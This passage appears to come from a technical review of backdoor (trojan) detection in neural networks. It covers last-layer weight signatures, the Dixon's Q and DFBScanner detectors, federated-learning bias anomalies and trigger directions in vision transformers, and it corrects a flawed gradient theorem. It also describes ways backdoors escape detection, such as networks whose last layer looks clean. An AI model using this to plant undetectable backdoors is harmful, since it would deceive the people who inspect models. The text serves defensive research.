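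For each last-layer weight, the entries $u$ in $G_T$ and $v$ in $G_A$ never have opposite signs, so $|u + v| = |u| + |v|$. The clean–trojaned gap is at least as large as the clean–augmented gap on every weight, and strictly larger wherever $v$ is not zero.

The two gaps can be equal on many weights. In the three-class example, let T contain the triggered image from class 1 and let A contain the one from class 2. The target row's weight on the trigger feature has a clean–augmented gap of 1 and a clean–trojaned gap of 2. Its weight on $e_1$ has a gap of 1 in both cases, because the image in A does not activate that feature. The gaps are also equal across the whole row of class 1, because A contains no image from that class. Only four of the twelve weights have a strictly larger clean–trojaned gap. For the whole layer, the inequality is strict whenever A is not empty, because every image in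 A adds 1 to the entry for the target's bias.

This result holds regardless of what the trigger looks like or how confident the network is. But it compares gradients at the same weights, so experiments are needed to show whether the weights of a fully trained network carry a visible mark.

### Testing the prediction on trained networks

To turn the prediction into a detector, Fields and colleagues average each row and sort the averages. They then compute

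$$Q = \frac{\text{largest average} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest average} - \text{smallest}}.$$

This is the statistic of Dixon's Q test, a standard test for one outlier in a small sample of normally distributed values. $Q$ is close to 1 if one row's average is far larger than all the others, and close to 0 if the two largest averages are nearly equal. For a network with eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence. The row with the largest average then belongs to the suspected target class.

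The main test used 174 trojaned and 502 benign networks from TrojAI, the research programme that Reese and colleagues describe. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* documents the full collection of 1,104 networks, half of which have a backdoor. The networks classify invented traffic signs on photographs of roads and have between 5 and 25 classes. Some triggers are solid-coloured polygons on the sign, while others are Instagram filters that alter the whole picture, such as by giving it a sepia tone.

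Triggers in this collection may attack one class, two classes or all of them, but Fields and colleagues' argument covers only triggers that work on every class. They tested 174 of the 552 available trojaned networks, a little under a third, which is about the share one would expect to have all-class triggers. Their test therefore probably left out the cases for which the theory makes a weaker prediction.

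With a threshold of 0.38, the detector missed 2% of the networks with polygon triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The table shows how the two error rates trade off at other thresholds.

| Trigger | Clean networks flagged | Backdoored networks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Filter | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Filter | 24.3% | 9.3% |
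| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |

For filters, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at 9% false alarms, but its table gives 16.3%. The table is almost certainly right, because the conference poster by Fields and colleagues reports 85% detection at 9% false alarms. The team measured these error rates on the same networks it used to set the thresholds, so the rates might be somewhat worse on new networks.

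Fields and colleagues tested whether class imbalance could explain the outlier, using a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. Class 0 has 210 training images and class 3 has 2,250. They trained one backdoored network with class 0 as the target and another with class 3, and the target row was a clear outlier in both. Two clean networks had no notable outlier despite the same imbalance. They then trained 20 more clean networks and 40 more backdoored ones, varying the target, the size and position of the trigger, and the share of poisoned data. $Q$ separated the two groups without error. Imbalance may contribute to the first steps of training, as in the three-class example, but it does not explain the outliers in these finished networks.

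A row's average also depends on its starting point. The TrojanNN attack takes a trained network and designs a trigger to excite particular neurons. The target row stood out clearly in two face-recognition networks attacked this way. In an age-estimation network, the target's average rose and the others fell, as predicted, but the detector still failed. The target row's average was unusually low in the comparable clean network, and the rise was too small to make it an outlier. An inspector with the clean network would have seen the change, but $Q$ measures only the final level.

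### When the average does not rise

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested last-layer inspection on a much more varied collection of networks. They trained 5,124 backdoored and 382 clean image classifiers, using 12 architectures, 4 datasets and 20 types of trigger. Their detector, DFBScanner, uses up to 62 statistics of each class's weights and bias, including the mean, the spread, the length of the class's weight row and its similarity to other rows. It combines these into one score per class and compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern for clean networks. If the two differ enough, it flags the network and identifies the class with the highest score as the target.

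On a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean networks. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, it caught 97.22%, but the false-positive rate rose to 4.19%. The average-weight test of Fields and colleagues caught only 64.08% of the backdoors in the smaller set, with 11.43% false positives, even after Yu and colleagues adjusted its threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset.

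DFBScanner's accuracy depends on statistics and thresholds that Yu and colleagues chose for each architecture and dataset, using a separate set of 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks. Someone inspecting a single unfamiliar network would not have such a set. The team also tested a more realistic case, in which an inspector downloads a batch of networks and looks for the outliers. With three backdoored networks for each architecture and dataset, the method found 51 of 54 and flagged none of the clean ones. The many clean networks in the batch served as the reference.

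The gap between the two detectors shows that a backdoor can mark the last layer without raising the target row's average. For a triggered image with features $a + \Delta$, the target class $t$ beats another class $j$ if

$$(W_t - W_j)\cdot a + (W_t - W_j)\cdot \Delta + (b_t - b_j) > 0.$$

When $j$ is the correct class, the first and last terms together are negative in a network that classifies the clean image correctly, so the middle term must outweigh them for the triggered image to be classified as the target. Raising the target's bias increases the target's score equally on triggered and clean images, so the other weights have to offset that increase on clean ones. Training can align the target row with $\Delta$ if $\Delta$ is large. Yu and colleagues argue that when $\Delta$ is small, longer rows help little, and training adjusts particular weights or the bias instead.

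A target row can align well with $\Delta$ without having a high average. ReLU features cannot be negative, but $\Delta$ is a difference between two sets of features, so it has negative entries wherever the trigger switches a feature off. Negative weights on those features improve the target row's alignment with $\Delta$ while lowering its average.

Yu and colleagues found several such patterns in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a ResNet-18 and a GoogLeNet whose trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole image, the target row had an ordinary median weight but the highest upper quartile of any class. In the ResNet-18, the target class also had the largest bias. In a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, two backdoors with barely visible triggers gave the target row a long tail of negative weights, which lowered its average. A trigger that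 suppresses features would produce this tail, though other causes are possible.

The target row's length is also unusual, but studies disagree on whether it is longer or shorter than the others. Yu and colleagues found that picking the class with the longest row, or with the highest average squared weight, was among the best single tests in most architectures. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), Gu, Javidi and colleagues found that the target row was consistently shorter. They trained most of their networks for 350 epochs (passes through the data), continuing long after the networks classified every training image correctly. At that stage, the rows of a clean network tend to become equally long and evenly spaced, a pattern called neural collapse. Yu and colleagues trained for 50 to 100 epochs, which may account for the difference.

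A shorter row can still have a higher average. The row $(3, -3)$ has length 4.2 and average 0, whereas $(1, 1)$ has length 1.4 and average 1. Fields and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two of the three weight distributions they plotted, where the target row had fewer negative weights and more small positive weights than the other rows.

### Biases and what they measure

A bias's gradient has no activation term, so the gradient of class $c$'s bias is the average of $p_c - y_c$ over the training images. This equals the average probability the network gives the class minus the share of images with that label. In the three-class example, the target's bias rises by 4/3 in the first step and the other two each fall by 2/3. Three ordinary images of class 3 would produce the same changes, because the features do not enter the calculation.

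Bilgin (2021), in *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning*, looked for backdoors in these biases. In federated learning, several clients each train a copy of a shared network on private data, and a server averages their updated weights. Bilgin simulated ten clients training on CIFAR-10. One client labeled pictures of cars with a racing stripe as "bird", and these pictures made up a third of its data. Bilgin measured how far each client's weights had moved from the shared network. Only the malicious client's last-layer biases moved abnormally far.

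The effect faded during training, disappearing after about seven rounds with one malicious client and about five with two that split the same total amount of poisoned data. When half the clients were malicious, their biases no longer stood out because there was no honest majority to compare them with. In the experiment with one malicious client, the biases were abnormal even though the shared network hardly learned the backdoor, so they can reveal that a client is trying to train the network towards the target label whether or not it succeeds.

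Bilgin explains the result by noting that a weight's gradient is multiplied by the activation, while the bias gradient is not. That alone does not make the bias gradient larger, because an activation can be greater than one. The connection with label shares explains the anomaly more clearly. It also suggests a source of false alarms, since an honest client with unusually many bird pictures would push the same bias in the same direction, at least until the network had learned to recognise birds.

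### Where the assumptions fail

**Non-negative features.** If features can be negative, adding them to a row may lower the row's average, and the sign argument for $G_T$ and $G_A$ also fails. For example, a feature that is 1 on a trigger input and −1 on a near-trigger input gives $u = 1$ and $v = -1$ in the target row, so the clean–trojaned gap is zero but the clean–augmented gap is not.

Vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, normalise their final features instead of passing them through a ReLU. Before any learned rescaling, the entries of the normalised vector add up to zero, so adding any multiple of it to a row of weights doesn't change the row's average. Yu and colleagues report that the average-weight test failed on vision transformers.

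It also failed on PreActResNet-18, where it found none of 72 backdoors with patch triggers, compared with 71 of 72 on the ordinary ResNet-18. The pre-activation version moves the ReLU to the start of each block, so the final features can be negative unless the designer adds another ReLU at the end. This may well explain the contrast, although the two architectures differ in other ways too. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* reports that the signature also fails to carry over to language models that process source code.

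The target row stands out when the backdoor has a single target class. In an "all-to-all" backdoor, each class has its own target, so the trigger turns class 1 into class 2, class 2 into class 3, and so on, with the last class turning into the first. Every row gains features from one other class. If the three-class example has one clean and one triggered image from each class, and the triggered images are labeled this way, all three row sums are zero after the first step, so no row stands out. The fixed sign pattern also disappears, because each class is now the target for some inputs and the correct class for others.

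DFBScanner nevertheless flagged all 120 all-to-all networks in Yu and colleagues' collection. It did so in its first stage, which compares the whole pattern of scores with that of clean networks and does not rely on finding a single outlier.

The argument assumes that source features survive the trigger, so that a stop sign with a sticker still gives the last layer much the same input as one without. If the trigger instead replaced the source features, so that each triggered image in the example had only $e_4$, the target's row sum after one step would be 4/3 instead of 8/3. It would also be 4/3 if the hidden layers gave triggered images the features of ordinary class-3 examples, $e_3$. In that second case, the last layer would simply receive extra class-3 examples, and nothing about its weights would be specific to a backdoor.

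The higher error rates for filters, which alter every part of an image, fit this explanation. So do the results of two TrojanNN attacks on a speech-recognition network. TrojanNN retrains only the layers after the neurons it targets. The average weight in the target row rose by almost twice as much when the attack targeted a fully connected layer near the end as when it targeted an earlier convolutional layer. Fields and colleagues suggest that the later attack left most of the feature extraction unchanged, which is a condition of their argument.

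How far the target class's weights shift depends partly on how much of the training data is poisoned. In the three-class example, the target's row sum after one step is proportional to the number of triggered images, provided that the clean classes are balanced. The relationship is weaker in trained networks. Across the TrojAI networks, Fields and colleagues found that the correlation between $Q$ and the share of poisoned data was 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for filter triggers.

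Gu, Javidi and colleagues measured the variation in row length as the standard deviation divided by the mean. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, this ratio was 0.009 for a clean network, 0.017 with 1% poison and 0.053 with 5%. On the German traffic signs, it was already 0.18 for a clean network and rose only to 0.28 with 20% poison. A change that would be obvious on CIFAR-100 could therefore be hard to detect on the traffic signs. Reese and colleagues advise setting the threshold from a large set of reference networks, because the natural variation between rows depends on the architecture and the dataset.

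### Why the mark does not show where the network recognises the trigger

The last layer's only input is the penultimate layer's features. If those features were the same with and without the trigger, the class scores would be the same too, whatever the last layer's weights. At least one earlier layer must therefore respond to the trigger before the last layer can use it.

The hidden layers can carry out more or less of the backdoor's computation. They may pass on a trace of the sticker as one feature among many, which the last layer then connects to the target class. This happens in the three-class example, and it shifts the target class's weights strongly. At the other extreme, the hidden layers may convert a stop sign with a sticker into the features of a speed-limit sign, so the last layer needs no special weights.

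An all-to-all backdoor cannot work by the simpler route, in which the trigger adds the same $\Delta$ to the features of every image. To turn class 1 into class 2 while clean images of class 1 keep their correct label, $\Delta$ has to raise the score of class 2 by more than that of class 1. By the same reasoning, it has to raise the score of class 3 by more than that of class 2, and the score of class 1 by more than that of class 3. These three conditions cannot all hold. The hidden layers must therefore change the features differently for different source classes, even though DFBScanner can detect such backdoors from the last layer alone.

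A network's hidden layers can learn an entire backdoor without any change to the last layer. Gu, Javidi and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights to a perfectly symmetrical set of rows and trained the rest of the network on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rate reached 90.65%, compared with 95.06% when the last layer was free to change.

Yu and colleagues obtained a similar result with a last layer taken from a clean network. The attack success rate fell by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on the traffic signs, so most of the backdoor's effect remained. DFBScanner detected only 11.7% and 2.5% of these networks, which shows that a network can contain a backdoor even when its last layer looks clean.

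Work on vision transformers examines the earlier layers more directly. These networks cut an image into patches and process them through a series of blocks. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the last layer takes only this token as input. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of images with and without the trigger through backdoored networks and computed the average difference in activations at each block. They then added this difference to the activations of clean images to test whether it set off the backdoor.

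Adding the difference to only the class token usually had no effect in early blocks. The share of clean images that switched to the target class then rose sharply over two or three blocks, whose position depended on the attack. For one nearly invisible trigger, the rise began at about block 5 or 6 of 12, at similar depths on three datasets, so the class token carried a usable signal of the trigger by about halfway through the network.

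With fixed patches, adding the average difference to all the tokens at once set off the backdoor from the earliest blocks. This is weaker evidence of early recognition, because adding the difference that early is almost the same as pasting the patch onto the image.

Karayalçin and colleagues also removed the trigger's direction from the weights. They edited the layer that first encodes the patches and the output matrices of every block, but left the last layer unchanged. Across 33 networks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Any changes the backdoor had made to the last layer were still there, but they had almost no effect once the earlier layers stopped supplying the signal.

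## Hidden layers: a theorem about error terms and the gap in its proof

In the last layer, every class has its own row of weights, and relabelling trigger inputs pushes each row in one direction only. A hidden neuron contributes to all the class scores at once, so its error term mixes the errors of all the classes. Take a hidden neuron $j$ that feeds the scores directly, and a trigger input with correct class $s$ and target class $t$. Back-propagation turns the input's label difference into a single number at the neuron:

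$$\varphi'(z_j)\,(W_{tj} - W_{sj}).$$

For an active ReLU neuron, this number is positive if the neuron supports the target more than the correct class and negative if it supports the target less. The sign therefore depends on the input's class, as it did for the toy network's shape neuron with stop signs and warning signs.

Theorem 4 of Zhu and colleagues, which they prove in an appendix, nevertheless extends the last-layer result to every layer. It states that at any weights, and for every single parameter, the gradient on the defence-augmented set is closer to the clean gradient than the trojaned gradient is:

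$$|\nabla_{\text{clean}} - \nabla_{\text{trojaned}}| > |\nabla_{\text{clean}} - \nabla_{\text{augmented}}|.$$

Zhu and colleagues had an attacker's use of the near-trigger inputs in mind, but the algebra is the same whoever adds them.

The absolute value signs are added here; the printed inequality has none. Without them it would already fail in the last layer, where the gaps are positive in some rows and negative in others. Zhu and colleagues probably meant absolute values, since they compare the sizes of the differences in the text around the theorem.

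### The proof, step by step

The theorem assumes squared loss. It also assumes that each neuron's activations have a nonzero sum over the ordinary inputs, over the trigger inputs, and over the near-trigger inputs. With ReLU neurons, this means every neuron must be active on at least one input in each group.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be. It excludes neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues found, because their activations over ordinary inputs add up to zero. An inspector would most like to find these neurons. The proof could drop the part of the condition that excludes them, because ordinary inputs cancel from both gaps.

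The proof begins with the last layer. Subtracting the gradients removes the predictions and leaves sums of activations multiplied by label differences. Zhu and colleagues then divide the clean–trojaned gap by the clean–augmented gap and obtain exactly 2 for every weight.

If $u$ is a weight's entry in $G_T$ and $v$ is its entry in $G_A$, the ratio is $(u+v)/u$, which equals 2 only if $v = u$. The proof gets 2 by replacing the sum over the near-trigger inputs with a second copy of the sum over the trigger inputs. This is valid if the two groups have matching activations and correct classes, but the theorem does not assume this.

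The last-layer conclusion mostly holds, because when features are non-negative, the clean–trojaned gap is always at least as large as the other gap. The activation condition makes it strictly larger throughout the target row, but the two gaps can be equal in other rows.

For the hidden layers, the proof uses the back-propagation rule. The weights and slopes in that rule are the same for all three training sets, and only the error terms depend on the labels. Since the inequality holds at the output, Zhu and colleagues conclude that it also holds at every earlier layer.

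### Where the inequality gets lost

The conclusion is correct for each input taken individually. A trigger input contributes equally to both gaps, and a near-trigger input contributes only to the clean–trojaned gap. Back-propagation does not change this, because a zero difference at the output produces a zero difference at every layer.

However, the gradient on a dataset is a sum over inputs, and each error term is a sum over neurons in the next layer. These sums have positive and negative parts that can cancel, so one total can be smaller than another even if each of its parts is larger in magnitude than the matching part of the other. For example, 3 and −3 are larger in magnitude than 2 and −1, but they add up to 0, while 2 and −1 add up to 1.

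This happens in a network with three classes, where class 3 is the target. A hidden neuron has outgoing weights 0, 2 and 1 to classes 1, 2 and 3. The question is how the labels change the gradient of the weight connecting this neuron to one in the layer below. All activations and slopes are 1. There is one trigger input, from class 1, and one near-trigger input, from class 2.

Relabelling the trigger input changes the gradient by the target's outgoing weight minus that of class 1, which is $1 - 0 = 1$. For the near-trigger input, the change is $1 - 2 = -1$. The clean–trojaned gap is the sum of these two changes, which is zero. The clean–augmented gap includes only the change from the trigger input, so it is 1.

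The full gradients confirm this. If no other neuron contributes to the scores, both inputs have the scores 0, 2 and 1. Under squared loss, the output errors are the scores minus the label, and the neuron's error term weights them by 0, 2 and 1. The table gives each input's contribution to the gradient of the incoming weight, before dividing by the number of inputs.

| Input | Clean | Trojaned | Augmented |
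|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger input, class 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Near-trigger input, class 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 7 |

For this weight, the trojaned gradient exactly equals the clean one, and restoring a correct label moves the gradient away from the clean value. Adding ordinary inputs would change all three columns by the same amount. Adding other neurons would change the scores and therefore the three totals, but not the differences between the totals. The example meets the theorem's conditions because every activation sum is non-zero.

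Following the gaps backwards from the output shows the exact step at which the proof fails.

| Class | Clean–trojaned gap at the output | Clean–augmented gap at the output | Outgoing weight | Clean–trojaned part | Clean–augmented part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 (target) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | | | | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the clean–trojaned entry is at least as large in magnitude as the clean–augmented one, both before and after multiplying by the weight. The inequality fails only when the neuron adds its three parts.

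*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) measures this kind of opposition by dividing the size of the summed contributions by the sum of their individual sizes. The ratio is 1 if all contributions have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely, as the two inputs do here. *Auto-tuning of Deep Neural Networks by Conflicting Layer Removal* (2021) describes an extreme case in the last layer. If all the images in a batch produce the same activations there, and every class is equally common, the batch's summed gradient does not depend on the labels.

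### How often this should happen

With the other two weights fixed as in the example, the inequality fails whenever the neuron's weight to class 2 lies between 1 and 3. More generally, it can fail at any neuron whose weight to the target class is larger than its weight to one source class but smaller than its weight to another. If the three outgoing weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution, as they might be at the start of training, the inequality fails for about 23% of neurons that are equally active on both inputs.

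A whole layer can still satisfy the inequality while many of its weights violate it. In that random case, the products $uv$ are positive on average because both contributions contain the same target weight. Over many neurons, this makes the inner product of $G_T$ and $G_A$ positive. Theorem 4 is the much stronger claim that the inequality holds for every weight.

Measurements on trained networks suggest that different classes often pull shared weights in opposite directions. *Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance* (2026) compares the gradients of six classes in a trained convolutional network. The average cosine between two classes was −0.077, with a standard deviation of 0.331. The six pairs of common and rare classes that conflicted most averaged −0.236. These are gradients of the ordinary loss, which also contain prediction errors, so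 they do not give the sign of $G_T \cdot G_A$. But the wide spread of the cosines makes it hard to defend an assumption that contributions from different classes always agree.

There is also some evidence that output error terms can be a good substitute for hidden ones. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (Yang, Huang and Liu, 2025) estimates how much each training example helps a model. The standard method takes inner products of gradients, which in each layer means multiplying the similarity of two inputs' activations by the similarity of their error terms. The paper replaces the error-term similarity in every layer with the one at the output.

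Yang and colleagues tested both methods while training a language model with 125 million parameters. They compared the results with the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over many random orders of adding the examples. Across 100 checkpoints, the simplified method had an average correlation of 0.96 with the Shapley value, compared with 0.90 for the full product. At one point the full product's correlation dropped to about −0.2. They attribute the difference between the methods to noise that builds up as error terms travel backwards.

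The same shortcut would make Theorem 4 hold for whole layers. The inner product of two label differences is always positive at the output, and using it in every layer of a ReLU network would make $G_T \cdot G_A$ positive throughout. The experiment suggests that this may be a reasonable approximation for ranking examples, which is some reason to expect the theorem's conclusion to hold more often than its proof justifies. But the experiment did not test the sign in each layer, and the shortcut would give the wrong answer for the counterexample.

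### Inputs that switch on different neurons

The inequality can fail when the inputs come from different source classes. It can also fail when they all come from the same class, because different inputs activate different neurons.

Suppose neuron $j$ feeds two neurons, $p$ and $q$, in the next hidden layer, with a weight of 1 to each. Raising the output of $p$ raises the target's margin over the correct class, and raising the output of $q$ lowers it by the same amount. The trigger input activates $p$ but not $q$, while the near-trigger input activates $q$ but not $p$. For a weight into $j$, the two inputs contribute 1 and −1, and the gaps are again 0 and 1. The activation condition does not prevent this, because adding one more input to each group, on which both $p$ and $q$ are active, gives every neuron a non-zero activation sum and contributes $1 - 1 = 0$ to the gradient difference.

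The gap arises because the proof states the back-propagation rule for a single input and then applies the result to the whole dataset. The slopes are the same across the three training sets but differ between inputs, so the output errors of all the inputs cannot be summed first and then sent backwards through a single set of slopes.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, describe a ReLU network as a collection of paths from input to output. A path carries a signal only if every neuron on it is active, so each input has its own active sub-network. They measure the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their inner product by the number of paths active on both. *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) derives a similar expression for the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer, which depends on the number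 of neurons active on both inputs.

These sub-networks change during training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh fixed the pattern of active neurons at different stages and trained only the remaining weights. Patterns from late in training led to about the same test accuracy as a normal network, but earlier patterns led to lower accuracy. Two inputs that use nearly the same sub-network at one checkpoint may therefore use different ones later.

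Gradients from unrelated inputs agree less in layers farther from the output. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied fully connected ReLU networks with random starting weights in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They assumed that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that any two inputs both activate the same quarter of the layer. They proved that, for a neuron $L$ layers from the output, the correlation between the two inputs' back-propagated gradients is $1/2^L$. This is 1/8 three layers back and about 0.001 ten layers back.

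If the contributions of one trigger input and one near-trigger input are normally distributed with equal spread, the inequality fails for about 32% of weights when the contributions have a correlation of 1/8, and about 35% when they are uncorrelated. It fails less often for large groups of inputs, because averaging brings out what the inputs have in common. With a pairwise correlation of 0.001 and a thousand inputs in each group, the two sums have a correlation of about 0.5, and the failure rate falls to 23%.

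The assumption of Balduzzi and colleagues is reasonable for two unrelated images. But a stop sign with a yellow square and the same sign with a slightly paler square share almost all their pixels, so they should both activate far more than a quarter of the neurons. This suggests a way to repair the theorem.

### A version of the theorem that holds

Suppose each trigger input has $m$ partners among the near-trigger inputs, with the same $m$ for every trigger input and no near-trigger inputs left over. Partners have the same correct class and the same Jacobian. The contribution $J_i^{\top} d_i$ depends only on the Jacobian and the correct class, so partners contribute equally, and

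$$G_A = m\, G_T.$$

The clean–trojaned gap is then $1 + m$ times the clean–augmented gap on every weight in every layer. This multiple holds for the whole gradient at once, so there is no need to carry an inequality from one layer to the next. With $m = 1$ the ratio is 2, as Zhu and colleagues found for the last layer. Their proof for that layer used the pairing without stating it.

In the counterexample, pairing would replace the near-trigger input from class 2 with one from class 1. The new input would contribute 1 instead of −1, and the gaps would be 2 and 1.

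The inequality can fail unless every trigger input has the same number of partners. Suppose the hidden neuron's outgoing weights are 0, 2 and 1.5, and the trigger group contains one input from each of classes 1 and 2. These inputs contribute 1.5 and −0.5 respectively, so $u = 1$. If only the class 2 input has a partner, then $v = -0.5$ and the clean–trojaned gap is 0.5, half the clean–augmented gap. The inequality therefore fails even though each near-trigger input has a perfect partner.

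Input-by-input pairing is sufficient but not necessary for $G_A = m\,G_T$. The label difference is the same for all inputs with the same correct class, so only the average Jacobian for each source class matters. The equation therefore also holds if the two groups have the same mix of source classes and the same average Jacobian within each class. Here $m$ is the size of the near-trigger group divided by the size of the trigger group, which need not be a whole number.

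Real partners never match exactly. Write the mismatch as $E = G_A - m\,G_T$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert G_T + G_A \rVert \ge (1+m)\lVert G_T\rVert - \lVert E\rVert,$$

so the clean–trojaned gap is larger whenever $\lVert E\rVert < m\lVert G_T\rVert$. The same argument works for a single layer, using only that layer's part of each vector. With equal groups, the mismatch can be almost as long as $G_T$ itself. If the near-trigger group is a tenth of the size of the trigger group, the guarantee covers only a mismatch of up to a tenth of that length.

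The approximate version is much weaker for single weights. A tiny mismatch can make a weight fail if its entry in $G_T$ is close to zero, even if the layer as a whole passes easily. Also, if the contributions of trigger inputs from different source classes largely cancel in some layer, $G_T$ is short there, and a modest mismatch may break the inequality.

The requirement that partners share a source class is hard to relax. For example, a warning sign with a yellow square is a poor partner for a stop sign with one. Label differences for two different source classes each have length $\sqrt 2$, and their inner product is 1, so the cosine between them is 1/2. The last-layer contributions of two inputs from different source classes therefore have a cosine of at most 1/2, even if their features are identical, and training usually makes their features less similar. *Class based Influence Functions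 for Error Detection* (2023) explains that the last-layer loss gradients of inputs from different classes become closer to perpendicular as training progresses.

### When two inputs have nearly the same Jacobian

Pairing is most plausible when both groups carry the same trigger on similar images and the network treats them alike. A network trained on the trojaned set treats them alike because it has learned to give both groups the target label. If a defender then corrects some of the labels, the repaired statement should describe the first gradient steps fairly well.

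The pairing becomes less accurate if the network learns to separate the two groups. A last-layer weight's entry in the Jacobian is a penultimate feature, so two inputs with identical Jacobians have identical features and identical scores. A network that labels one image "speed limit" and its partner "stop" must therefore have different Jacobians for them, so the pairing cannot be exact once the network has fitted the augmented labels. The distance between the two images' penultimate features must be at least the difference between their margins for the target, divided by the length of $W_t - W_s$.

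Small differences between inputs can also matter more in hidden layers than in the last one. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) analyses very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random weights. When the input moves, the last-layer part of the Jacobian changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. The bound on the hidden-layer part is weaker and involves the square root of that distance.

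The square root comes from neurons switching on or off. For two inputs of length 1 that are 0.1 apart, about 3% of random ReLU neurons are active on one input and not on the other. Each switch changes a slope from 0 to 1 or back, however little the input moved. The vector of slopes therefore changes by about 25% of its length. If the inputs are 0.01 apart, it changes by about 8%, so a tenfold reduction in distance reduces the change only about threefold.

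For equal groups, a mismatch of 0.25 is well within what the repaired statement allows, as long as the trigger inputs do not cancel one another. The margin is smaller for deeper networks. In Bietti and Mairal's bound for deep convolutional networks, the square-root term grows slightly faster than the number of layers, while their bound on the length of the Jacobian grows only as the square root of that number. All these results are for random weights, but a backdoored network has learned to react sharply to a small patch, so its Jacobian may change faster around the trigger than a random network's would.

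### Other architectures

The repaired statement uses only the network's Jacobian, so it applies to any architecture, but the pairing is more likely in some architectures than in others.

In a convolutional layer, a filter weight's gradient is another signed sum, taken over all positions in the image, because the same filter may support the target in one corner and oppose it in another. But Bietti and Mairal proved that the Jacobian of a very wide convolutional network changes little if the image shifts or bends slightly, and that pooling over larger areas makes it more tolerant of shifts. Images whose trigger squares are a few pixels apart could therefore still be good partners.

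*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a related result: in random convolutional networks, with high probability, the gradient of the output with respect to the input changes little within a small ball around that input. Error terms contain the same backward products of weights and slopes, so they should be similarly stable in such networks. However, the activations that multiply them also have to match.

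Residual connections preserve agreement between inputs because a residual block adds its output to its input, so the error signal can travel backwards around the block without passing through any ReLU. For residual networks without batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the correlation falls as $(3/4)^L$ instead of $1/2^L$. With batch normalisation it falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$, where $\beta$ is a factor that scales each block's contribution. For 100 layers, they predict a correlation of 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$. Under the same normal approximation as before, one trigger input and one near-trigger input would violate the inequality on about 17% of weights in the first case and 33% in the second.

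Balduzzi and colleagues also tested untrained convolutional networks on batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. The similarity between different images' gradients disappeared quickly as they added layers to networks without residual connections, but was still visible at 50 layers in networks that had them. They expect gradients to become less noisy during training, but did not measure this.

Residual connections do not solve the problem of mixed source classes. The signal that bypasses the blocks is the target's row of last-layer weights minus the correct class's row, and this difference varies with the source class. The connections therefore carry the conflict in the counterexample back to earlier layers.

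If activations can be negative, two inputs with identical error terms can still cancel in a hidden layer, as they can in the last layer. Partners therefore need matching activations as well as matching slopes. The condition on the whole Jacobian already covers both.

However, Bietti and Mairal showed that the square root disappears in very wide networks with one hidden layer if the activation function is smooth enough. The whole Jacobian then changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs of length 1, and for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, by at most about 1.75 times that distance. Softplus is also never negative, so it avoids both problems.

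In a transformer, each attention head computes a weighted average $\sum_k \alpha_k v_k$ of vectors from different tokens, with weights $\alpha_k$ that depend on the input. During backpropagation, each token receives error in proportion to its weight, so two prompts with the same trigger phrase but different surrounding text can send the error to different tokens. Error also flows back through the attention scores, from which the head computes its weights, and this adds another sum whose terms can be positive or negative. Raising the score of token $k$ changes the head's output at the rate $\alpha_k (v_k - \sum_i \alpha_i v_i)$. These rates sum to zero over all the tokens, so in any given direction some must be positive and others negative unless all are zero.

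A defender who has both groups of prompts can check the pairing directly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compares gradients for the same task under different prompt templates by measuring the cosine between them, how often their signs disagree, and the fraction of their average length lost when they are averaged. Computing these measures layer by layer for the contributions $J_i^{\top} d_i$ of trigger and near-trigger prompts would show where the two groups agree. A large loss of length in one layer would suggest that $G_A$ may not be a positive multiple of $G_T$ there.

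## From a single gradient to the trained weights

Every comparison so far, including those in Theorem 4 of Zhu and colleagues and its repaired version, has kept the weights fixed and changed only the labels. But an inspector usually has trained networks to compare, and two networks trained on different labels share the same weights only until the first training step.

### How far two training runs can drift apart

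Two copies of a network start from the same weights $\theta_0$. One is trained on the clean set and the other on the trojaned set, using all $n$ inputs at every step. After one step at learning rate $\eta$, their weights differ by $(\eta/n)(G_T + G_A)$. From the second step on, each copy computes its gradient at its own weights, so the predictions no longer cancel.

Let $g$ and $g'$ be the loss gradients on the two sets, $\theta_t$ and $\theta'_t$ the weights after $t$ steps, and $\delta_t$ the distance between them. The difference between the gradients splits into two parts:

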